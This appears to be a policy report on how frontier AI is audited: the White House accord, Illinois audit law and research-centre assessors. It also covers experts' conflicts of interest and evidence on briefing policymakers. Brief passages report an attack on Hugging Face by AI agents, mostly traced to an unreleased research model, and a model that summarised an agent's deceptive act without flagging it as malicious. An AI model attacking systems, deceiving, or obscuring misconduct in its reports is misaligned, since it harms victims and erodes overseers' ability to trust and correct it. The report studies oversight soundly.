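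### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

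*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards, so an auditor who starts on time may have no settled standards to audit against for a month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement also sets no date for the auditors to finish.

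According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or narrow the audit to exclude the main risks. A superficial audit could therefore fulfil a company's promise just as a thorough one would. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the criticism is sound.

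The auditors' reports go to the board, and the accord apparently doesn't require companies to pass them to the government. In October, the administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials may therefore hear about a failure without having been told about the weakness an auditor found beforehand.

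### Audits required by Illinois law

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves the developer to choose and pay its auditor, but sets conditions. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make them read everything at its offices and forbid them to take notes.

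The main weakness is that the auditor only checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Suppose a company decides to add safeguards only when a model can complete 9 of 10 steps in a hazardous task, and its new model completes 8. An auditor could confirm that the company had followed its framework without considering whether 9 was a safe threshold.

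The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. The developer must explain any redactions, and the state will need someone who can judge whether the explanation is plausible.

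A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audits, because the Illinois law lets developers comply by following a federal law with equivalent audit requirements, if the state accepts it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, includes a subtitle on independent verification.

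### Research centres as assessors

The US government could also turn to research organisations it already funds. The Defense Department would designate the assessors under the proposal for federally funded centres to test models covered by the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These organisations have secure facilities and have already worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

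The centres would give the NSA's director a second opinion, though the Federation of American Scientists accepts that this would take extra time and money. Time may be harder to find than money, because access before a wider release is limited to 30 days.

For classified work, this arrangement is better than letting the developer choose its auditor. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would select them, so a centre that often disagreed with the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The government could reduce this risk by publishing how often the centres and the NSA reached different conclusions, without naming the models.

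| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI in full; the public with redactions |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company's board committee |
| Illinois law | The company, within legal limits | The company | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions |
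| Research-centre proposal | The Defense Department | The government | The agencies that decide |

### The intelligent customer problem

In public procurement, an "intelligent customer" is a buyer who knows enough to specify the work and to tell whether the supplier did it well. A government without AI experts can check that a report arrived on time and covered every subject in the contract, but it can't easily judge whether the tests were hard enough. It may therefore mistake a weak test that finds nothing for evidence that a model is safe.

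METR's investigators knew enough to see that their first set of transcripts might have left out important activity. An official without their training might have accepted the set without realising this. Like a government with outside evaluators, METR relied on analysis it had not done itself when it used GPT-5.6 Sol. The model once summarised an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious, and the investigators noticed.

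Checking an evaluator's tests takes fewer people than running them all. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and misreports 50 of the results. If government staff have access to the model and rerun 60 of the tests at random, they have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was misreported. Rerunning tests would not reveal that the evaluator had chosen the wrong ones. For that, the government needs a few senior people who have designed evaluations themselves, and they would have to keep doing some testing of their own because the methods change quickly.

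### Private governance bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving private organisations much of the oversight as well as the testing. The government would authorise and supervise several of these organisations, and developers could choose whether to join. Developers that met the required standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused their models.

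Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Ball wants them to oversee whole companies, including models that only employees use. The Hugging Face attack supports this broader oversight, because METR attributes about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Rules covering only models on sale would not have applied to most of those agents.

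But these bodies would compete for the business of the companies they oversee, and the least demanding one might attract the most members. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, yet officials would still have to notice falling standards before they could withdraw an authorisation. This is a harder form of the intelligent customer problem, because officials would be judging the people who judge the tests.

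The legal protection makes mistakes more harmful. If a lenient body certified a developer and a criminal then used its model for fraud, the victims might be unable to recover their losses from the developer. The government could try protection that expires after a year, and renew it only if its own testers' spot checks agreed with the private body's findings.

### Work that needs public staff

Some work is difficult to outsource completely. Evaluators without security clearances can't judge a model against classified threats. A cleared research centre could, but only if officials knew which secrets were relevant and shared them.

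Comparing companies' models is also difficult when each company hires its own auditor, because the auditors may use different tests. Suppose one auditor finds that attacks on a model's safeguards succeed 5% of the time with a single attempt, and another finds that attacks on a rival's model succeed 20% of the time with ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the first model's safeguards are weaker despite the lower figure, because ten attempts would break them about 40% of the time. Government testers could run the same test on both models.

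Outsiders can make comparisons too if the companies cooperate. METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in an earlier report, according to The Decoder. But a company that expects to do badly can refuse to take part. A government can make participation compulsory, though it would first have to pass a law.

Officials also have to decide whether to warn the public or ask a developer to delay a release. A contractor can advise them, but ministers and agency heads are accountable for the decision, and they may have to make it before any outside evaluator has access. METR's team arrived at OpenAI 16 days after the last major activity in the attack on Hugging Face, and only because OpenAI had agreed.

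## Whose interests do the experts bring with them?

Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for an AI company, may want to work for one, or rely on one for access to its models. Others work in government because a donor with strong views on AI risk pays their salary. These ties can lead to capture, where a public body's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it is meant to assess. Donors' priorities can skew advice in much the same way, even though donors are not being assessed. Such ties are easy to find in AI policy, but there is little evidence that they have changed anyone's assessment of a model.

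### Former laboratory staff

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that in 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal sat on a committee that was considering licences for AI. A former OpenAI employee might favour licensing because they had seen dangerous capabilities up close, or because OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a small rival. The advice would be the same in both cases, and even the adviser might not be sure of the reason.

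Experts also bring their old employer's assumptions, which no register of interests records. Geoffrey Irving, for example, used to believe that safety research belonged in the companies. But some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there, according to Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the organisation behind the Horizon Fellowship (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023)).

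### Officials who may join a company later

An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to go easy on it. US Tech Force recruits have some grounds for that hope, because OpenAI is among the companies that promise to consider them for jobs. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, would not "dismiss" the risk of conflicts but thought the benefits were often greater. Kupor promised not to let former private-sector employees make procurement decisions, which addresses conflicts involving their past employers but not the companies they hope to join.

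The best-documented British case is Matt Clifford's. He had advised the prime minister on AI and been vice-chair of AISI. He was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, when officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. The science minister described these terms in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026).

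Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, but he agreed to stay until 6 November under stricter terms. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

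ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Both organisations said that Clifford had no part in their dealings, and nobody has accused him of anything improper. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy raised a different problem, which recusal at ARIA could not solve. He said that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company may weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution.

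Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald promised to review the department's processes but did not answer that question. The department should answer it before the next case, because officials will find it awkward to withdraw terms they have already agreed with someone.

### Fellowships and their funders

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The fellows came through the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy had set up. Lazzaro recounts that the three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a fellow. Critics feared that the fellows would draw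 Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules on more immediate harms.

Open Philanthropy had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. Fellows and their hosts choose the work, which had included auditing AI tools for equity. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson later told Fortune that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. Horizon still pays its fellows' salaries, while the host directs everything they do, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

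These replies address the suspicion that a donor tells fellows what to say. But a donor can also affect policy by choosing which kinds of expert to fund. If one foundation pays for 15 specialists in catastrophic risk and nobody pays for specialists in biased welfare systems, Congress will hear more about catastrophes, even if all 15 give honest advice.

Later reporting examined whether the fellows had affected policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows who had worked on export controls, which many people in the effective altruism movement support. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about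 export controls, and some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

A similar dispute concerns Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House on loan from a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. Senator Ted Cruz argued that arrangements like this let funders shape federal policy. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary. The article concedes that donors often support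 people who already agree with them, so the shared view on chips doesn't show that the money produced it.

### Company resources for a public laboratory

A public body can depend on companies even if none of its staff have worked for one. AISI gets models only when developers offer them, and in September *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. An institute that relies on developers for access has a reason to word its criticism of them gently.

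Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will also depend on companies for much of its equipment. Press reports in October 2026 said that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million, twice the government's own £100 million. The £200 million figure comes from the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). According to the announcement, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

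Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' contribution is cash. The laboratory can't pay a biologist or buy a freezer with model credits. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since a developer sets its own prices. The announcement gives no period for the government's £100 million, so nobody can yet work out how much the laboratory will depend on the companies in a given year.

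The laboratory's first tasks are to detect new biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The companies' help creates little conflict there, because they would also like those projects to succeed. But the laboratory will also study biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that one of OpenAI's models helped novices grow a dangerous virus, they would have to publish or report the finding while relying on OpenAI's credits to run their own software. Moving that software to another model could take months.

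The government says the laboratory will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and it wants philanthropic funding for it too. A written promise from both companies to continue credits and access for a fixed period, whatever the laboratory finds, would be a stronger protection. The government could also keep the testing of the donors' models at AISI, which has its own budget.

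### The cost of keeping company people out

Companies build nearly all of the leading models, so a government that refused anyone with company ties could not hire most of the people who have trained one. Under that rule, AISI could not have hired its chief technology officer or its chief scientist. CAISI lost Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, though no named official has said that those jobs were the reason.

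A Fortune opinion article from December 2025 makes this argument for David Sacks, a technology investor who was advising President Trump on AI. It accepts that Sacks and his friends would benefit from the administration's AI policies, but calls this "probably a small price to pay" for competence. The government had given Sacks ethics waivers to work on matters that conflict-of-interest law would normally bar him from. The ethics expert Kathleen Clark called the waivers a "sham" that lacked rigorous analysis, according to Michigan Public (2025).

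The argument is stronger for evaluators than for Sacks. Many people can advise a president on AI policy, but few know how a developer might train a model to do well on a safety test. An evaluator's work is also easier to check, because a colleague can repeat the test.

### Does a conflict change people's judgement?

Someone with a conflict of interest has a reason to favour one side, but may not act on it. Suppose former OpenAI staff at an institute approve OpenAI's safeguards in 8 of 10 reviews, while their colleagues approve them in 5 of 10. The former OpenAI staff may be favouring their old employer, or they may understand the safeguards better. If everyone reviewed the same transcripts without knowing which company's model had produced them, and the gap disappeared, favouritism would be the more likely explanation. AISI could run such a test at little cost.

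Nobody appears to have published one. The closest evidence from AI comes from METR, which admitted that worry about future invitations affected some judgement calls in its Hugging Face report. Evaluators rarely describe this pressure themselves.

Researchers have studied older regulators more closely. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15 years of votes by experts who advise the American medicines regulator. Experts with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product than those with no ties. Experts who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. If AI panels are similar, a member who advises only OpenAI is a bigger concern than one who advises OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

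Evidence on how the prospect of an industry job affects officials is mixed. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed lawyers at the US securities regulator. Those who later joined firms that defend clients against the regulator had generally won tougher outcomes, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill, although lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. AI evaluators could respond either way. Finding a serious flaw can impress a developer's safety team, but it may displease the developer if it delays a launch.

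### Safeguards and what they cost

AISI's arrangements are the easiest to examine because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes registers of interests for senior appointees. According to *Registers of interest in DSIT*, these cover ministers' appointees and members of boards and committees, so they would not normally list the shares of the researcher who runs a test.

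| Safeguard | AISI | CAISI | Expert panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public registers for senior appointees | Under federal ethics rules | UN members disclose interests to the UN; EU experts declare them publicly |
| Recusal | In the chair's terms | Required by federal law where an employee's own finances are at stake | No general rule known |
| Divestment | The chair sold AI holdings | Staff may have to sell shares | EU experts must be independent of AI providers |
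| Waiting period | Standard civil service rules on later jobs | Federal limits on representing a new employer to the government | None known |
| Publication | Some research and broad findings | Methods and some results, mostly on Chinese models | Full reports, but EU alerts can stay private |

Of the safeguards, disclosure deters the fewest recruits, though some people dislike publishing their finances. It depends on officials keeping the register complete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford's role on the advisory board of an AI investment fund at Hakluyt, a consultancy, was missing from the public register. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told the department about the role. Clifford said that it was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings.

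Recusal lets people keep their shares and outside jobs, but it takes them away from the work they know best. A former Anthropic engineer who can't assess Anthropic's models can still help test OpenAI's, but an ARIA chair who must leave the room whenever AI funding comes up can do much less of the job.

Divestment removes the financial motive but can be very expensive. When Ian Hogarth became AISI's first chair in June 2023, he held shares in four companies within its scope. He sold three of these holdings, including Anthropic, and gave up any personal gain from the fourth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The sale price was the shares' value on the day he became chair. A stake worth £100,000 that day would have brought him £100,000 even if it had risen to £150,000 by the time of the sale. These terms stopped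 Hogarth from profiting from AISI's decisions, but few researchers with most of their savings in company shares would accept them.

Waiting periods address conflicts of interest over an expert's next job. Clifford's terms as the prime minister's adviser restricted investment decisions and advice at his venture capital firm for ten weeks after he left, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). They would not have kept him from joining an AI developer. If the wait were six months and unpaid, a researcher who had earned £145,000 a year for two years would average £116,000 a year over the whole period. The government could pay people while they wait, at £72,500 each, but should probably do so only for those who have seen rival companies' secrets or helped to write policy.

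Mixed funding matters mainly for fellowships and for laboratories like the new one for biosecurity. Horizon describes its donors as ideologically diverse, but Good Ventures, another Moskovitz foundation, gave about 99% of the money in the gifts for 2023 listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The other three donors gave $140,000 between them. If no donor could provide more than a quarter of the total, these four could have supported a budget of only $20,000, because the smallest donor gave $5,000. Congress could solve this more easily by paying for fellows itself. Most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, so fifteen would cost about $1.6 million a year before benefits.

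Publication helps recruitment and lets outsiders look for bias from any source. But companies control much of the evidence. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give MPs the unredacted version of a METR report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Writing for the company, White (2026) said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing details could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. MPs could ask for AISI staff to read the full report in confidence and say whether the redactions hide anything important, though AISI also needs Anthropic's goodwill.

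## Does contact with researchers change what policymakers believe and decide?

Contact with researchers can change what policymakers believe, and one large experiment found that it also changed what they did. That experiment concerned tax reminder letters, a policy that is cheap, well studied and hardly controversial. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on frontier AI, so the best evidence comes from other fields, and only some of it applies.

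Organisations rarely check whether contact between researchers and policymakers works. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (2022), Oliver and colleagues found more than 1,900 schemes at over 500 organisations around the world, but evaluations of only about 6% of them. The evaluated schemes may not be typical, since an organisation that expects a poor result has little reason to commission an evaluation.

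### Four outcomes to keep apart

Suppose a researcher briefs an official about the model that passed 6 of 10 steps in a hazardous task. The official might learn that the testers allowed only one attempt per step (a gain in knowledge) or tell a colleague that the model now seems more dangerous (a change in stated belief). The official might also cite the test in a memo (a use of evidence in text) or advise the minister to restrict the model (a decision).

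Policymakers' beliefs and decisions can each change without the other. Researchers distinguish three ways of using research. Instrumental use directly informs a decision, and conceptual use changes how someone understands a problem. In tactical use, someone cites research simply to win an argument, as an official might cite a test of an AI model they had already decided to restrict. Counting citations in memos doesn't show which kind of use occurred.

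### What officials knew at the start

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a baseline for AI, from surveys of 524 elected officials in American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Across both years, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict. The surveys measured how informed officials felt rather than what they knew, and did not cover state or federal officials, who are more likely to deal with frontier risks. Most of the local officials did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

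Their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, and the news coverage that followed probably explains much of the change.

A before-and-after survey can make a training course look effective when it is not. If a university had taught these officials about AI during that year and surveyed them at the start and end, it would have recorded an 18-point rise in support for regulation even if the course had no effect. To measure the course's effect, the university would need a similar group of officials who did not take it, preferably chosen by lottery. The studies of Congress, Brazilian mayors and Pakistani officials all used random assignment.

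### The trial in Congress

In 2019, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a scheme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, focusing on child and family policy (*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the scheme or to a control group, which received publicly available research materials.

The scheme's policy associate first asked each office's staff what they were working on and what evidence would help. The organisers then matched the office with a small team of researchers and arranged a meeting. They had trained the researchers to work with Congress and to follow the rules on lobbying. Staff could ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, a witness for a hearing or comments on a draft bill. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. This suggests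 that congressional staff will use researchers if somebody makes them easy to reach.

About six months later, staff in the offices that received the scheme rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues than staff in the control group did. The trial found no difference in how much they valued research for making specific decisions or defending a position. The 7% result was only just statistically significant by the usual test. If the three comparisons were independent, luck alone would produce at least one such result about 14% of the time.

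The effect on bill text was larger. The offices introduced 405 bills about children and families in six months, and 108 of them contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices in the scheme than in the control group introduced at least one such bill, but don't make clear whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill. If the two groups were the same size, the scheme added about 14 offices per 100 if the difference is relative, or about 23 if it is in percentage points.

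A bill counted if it cited a study or called for one, so these bills did not necessarily rest on better evidence. A bill ordering research on AI agents would count even if its sponsor had ignored all existing research. The trial also didn't test whether members voted differently or whether any of the bills became good law.

The same trial randomised 226 researchers. Those in the control group, who received ordinary training materials, had less contact with policymakers over time, while contact stayed roughly constant for those in the scheme. Organised support seems to help keep researchers willing to respond to requests, which translators need them to do.

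Crowley and colleagues run the scheme they tested. Collaborators in Texas have also used it with about 20 state legislators, but a trial by researchers with no stake in the scheme would provide more evidence.

Researchers often use text as an outcome because much of it is public. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, also used it in a trial to examine state legislators' use of research in public discourse. But someone has to read research before it can reach a speech or a bill. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that adding such evidence to materials on behavioural health affected Democratic and Republican legislators' engagement differently. A briefing on AI that interests one party's staff may need rewriting for the other's.

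### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

The strongest evidence on decisions comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on tax reminder letters. An instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed a sample letter and described how much such letters had increased payment in earlier trials. Attendees also took home a short policy brief.

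Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns. In the control group, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised a town's chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so about 4 more towns used reminders for every 100 mayors invited.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error from about zero to 21 extra towns per 100. But the mayors' answers gave almost the same result as those of tax officials, who had less reason to please the researchers. The session had no effect on whether towns used online procurement, which it did not cover, so it is less likely that the mayors who attended had simply become keener on reform in general.

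The session also affected what people believed about the letters. The instructor had given 12% as the main estimate of their effect on tax payments. In the control towns, the average guess was about 7 points away from this figure, and attendance reduced that error by about a fifth. Tax officials' guesses also improved, although they had not attended. The mayors may have passed the policy brief on to them, in which case the brief was a cheap and quite effective way to translate research.

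Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that the mayors responded simply to hearing about the letters, rather than to the evidence that the letters worked, so a recommendation without evidence might have been as effective. They also couldn't observe whether the towns collected more tax.

### How officials weigh a study

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues gave 764 Brazilian officials the chance to buy the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up about $36 worth of tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. After seeing a result, most of them moved their estimate towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

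How far they should have moved depends on how reliable the study was. In the standard model, known as Bayesian updating, the new estimate is

old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate),

where *k* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Variance measures uncertainty, so a noisy study has a large variance and a small *k*.

Suppose an official thinks that an AI model raises novices' success in a laboratory task by 10 percentage points, and a new study puts the increase at 30. If the study's estimate is as precise as the official's, the weight on the study, *k*, is one half, and the official should move to 20. If the study's variance is nine times that of the official's estimate, *k* is one tenth, and the official should move only to 12. Someone who ignores the margin of error will move by the same amount in both cases.

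*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants estimated the probabilities of a programme's possible effects, saw new results and then revised their estimates. The experimenters randomly varied the results and the margins of error. Participants paid too little attention to the margins of error and changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. As a result, they were too confident, and their range of likely effects was 31% narrower than it should have been. The researchers' biases were not significantly smaller than the officials'.

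The Brazilian officials similarly gave too little weight to sample size. A study from Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under simple assumptions, it deserved about 11 times the influence relative to the officials' earlier views, but they gave it less than twice as much. However, Hjort and colleagues found no general preference for good news, which conflicts with the other study discussed here. The two studies also differ in their participants and methods, so it would be unwise to assume that officials always favor good news.

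Only 162 of 526 eligible workshop participants completed Vivalt and Coville's survey, mainly because interviewers had to interview them during breaks. The participants had also chosen to attend a week-long workshop on impact evaluation. If people with that much interest in evidence neglect the margin of error, busy ministers probably do too.

Better presentation helps somewhat. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to a sample size than to an equivalent confidence interval. This supports telling a minister that "12 of 40 novices succeeded" instead of giving a percentage and a range. But a large sample can mislead in AI testing, where the bigger doubt is often whether the test measured the right thing. A company could run 10,000 harmless questions past its model and report an impressive number that shows very little about how the safeguards would withstand a skilled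 attacker.

### Teaching officials to judge evidence

A trial in Pakistan suggests that officials can learn to judge evidence better. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) studied about 200 recruits to the elite civil service at a training academy. The paper calls them "deputy ministers", but they were not politicians. A lottery gave some a textbook on telling cause from correlation and the others a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays about their book, watched a lecture by its author and discussed how to use it at work. The academy counted the course towards graduation, and the best essays won prizes.

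The training improved knowledge. Several months later, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular assessments of research methods and public policy. A gain of 0.5 would typically move a student from the middle of the class to above about 69% of it. The academy designed the assessments itself, so the results are more convincing than scores on a quiz written by the trainers.

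Stated beliefs also changed. After the full course, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative evidence about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* reports that they would pay about $9.50 of their own money and $5,000 of public money for the results of a randomised trial. Their essays used phrases like "correlation is not causation" more often, but this is weak evidence of a change in belief because they had just been told to summarise a book on the subject.

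The recruits then chose between a programme to treat schoolchildren for worms and one to build school computer labs, a choice that officials of similar rank faced. The organisers suggested the computer labs, then showed everyone a trial in which deworming had raised earnings 20 years later. The share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80% in the econometrics group, while the others became no more likely to choose it.

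The officials made that choice in a survey, but a later presentation, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer's *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2023), covers what they did in their jobs. A year after the course, the econometrics group was twice as likely to recommend funding for deworming and asked for three times as much money. Their recommendations on school and orphanage renovations, for which they had seen no trial evidence, did not change.

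These are very large effects for one course, and they should be read with caution because the researchers registered the trial more than two years after the training began. They registered it, with its hypotheses about funding recommendations, only in December 2022 (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, registry entry). Registration that late doesn't prevent researchers from choosing the outcomes that happened to turn out well. A second trial, with 230 tax officers, was meant to test whether the training also affected tax collection, but the researchers had not yet analysed it in January 2023.

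The test also rewarded officials for following a single study. A good adviser on AI would have to ask what other studies had found and why they disagreed. The trial in Pakistan doesn't show that the recruits had learned to do this.

### When officials ignore their own results

Governments sometimes fail to act on evidence even when they produced it themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents, such as a reworded letter. The cities later adopted the new version after 27% of the trials.

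Some of the changes had not worked, so cities could not be expected to adopt them all. But the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones they adopted. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a communication that the city already sent. A department can easily change the wording of a bill it mails every month, while a new letter needs a budget and someone to manage it.

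The cities' staff had worked with researchers, knew about the trials and had agreed to run them, so more contact would probably not have made much difference. They needed an easy way to turn the trial results into routine practice.

| Study | Knowledge | Stated belief | Evidence in text | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Tested only for researchers | Research rated 7% more valuable for understanding issues | More offices introduced bills with research language | Not measured |
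| Brazilian mayors | Not tested separately | Estimates about a fifth closer to the research figure | Not measured | About 10 more towns per 100 attending used reminders |
| Development bank workshops | Not measured | People updated, but neglected the margin of error | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pakistani officials | Exam scores up 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations | Quantitative evidence rated 1.5 points higher out of 5 | More causal language, in essays on the subject | Twice as likely to recommend funding for deworming |
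| US cities | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 27% of trials led to adoption, with no comparison group |

Fellowships are missing from the table because the best study of them, by Harvard's People Lab, followed the fellows' careers rather than the decisions of the offices where they worked. A fellow who spends a year or more in an office presumably affects it more than one meeting does, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

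### What carries over to frontier AI

Policymakers' demand for research very likely extends to AI. Congressional staff requested research, and Brazilian officials gave up lottery tickets for a study. Local officials who feel badly informed about AI have even more reason to want help. A translator who asks an office what it needs, as the scheme in Congress did, should find plenty to do.

Officials probably also neglect uncertainty when they judge AI research, where doing so may do more damage. A mayor who overestimates the effect of a tax letter wastes a little money, but a minister who treats an early safety test as conclusive might allow the release of a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Translators are therefore right to state the uncertainty, but putting a margin of error in the report isn't enough. They also have to show the official what it means for the decision.

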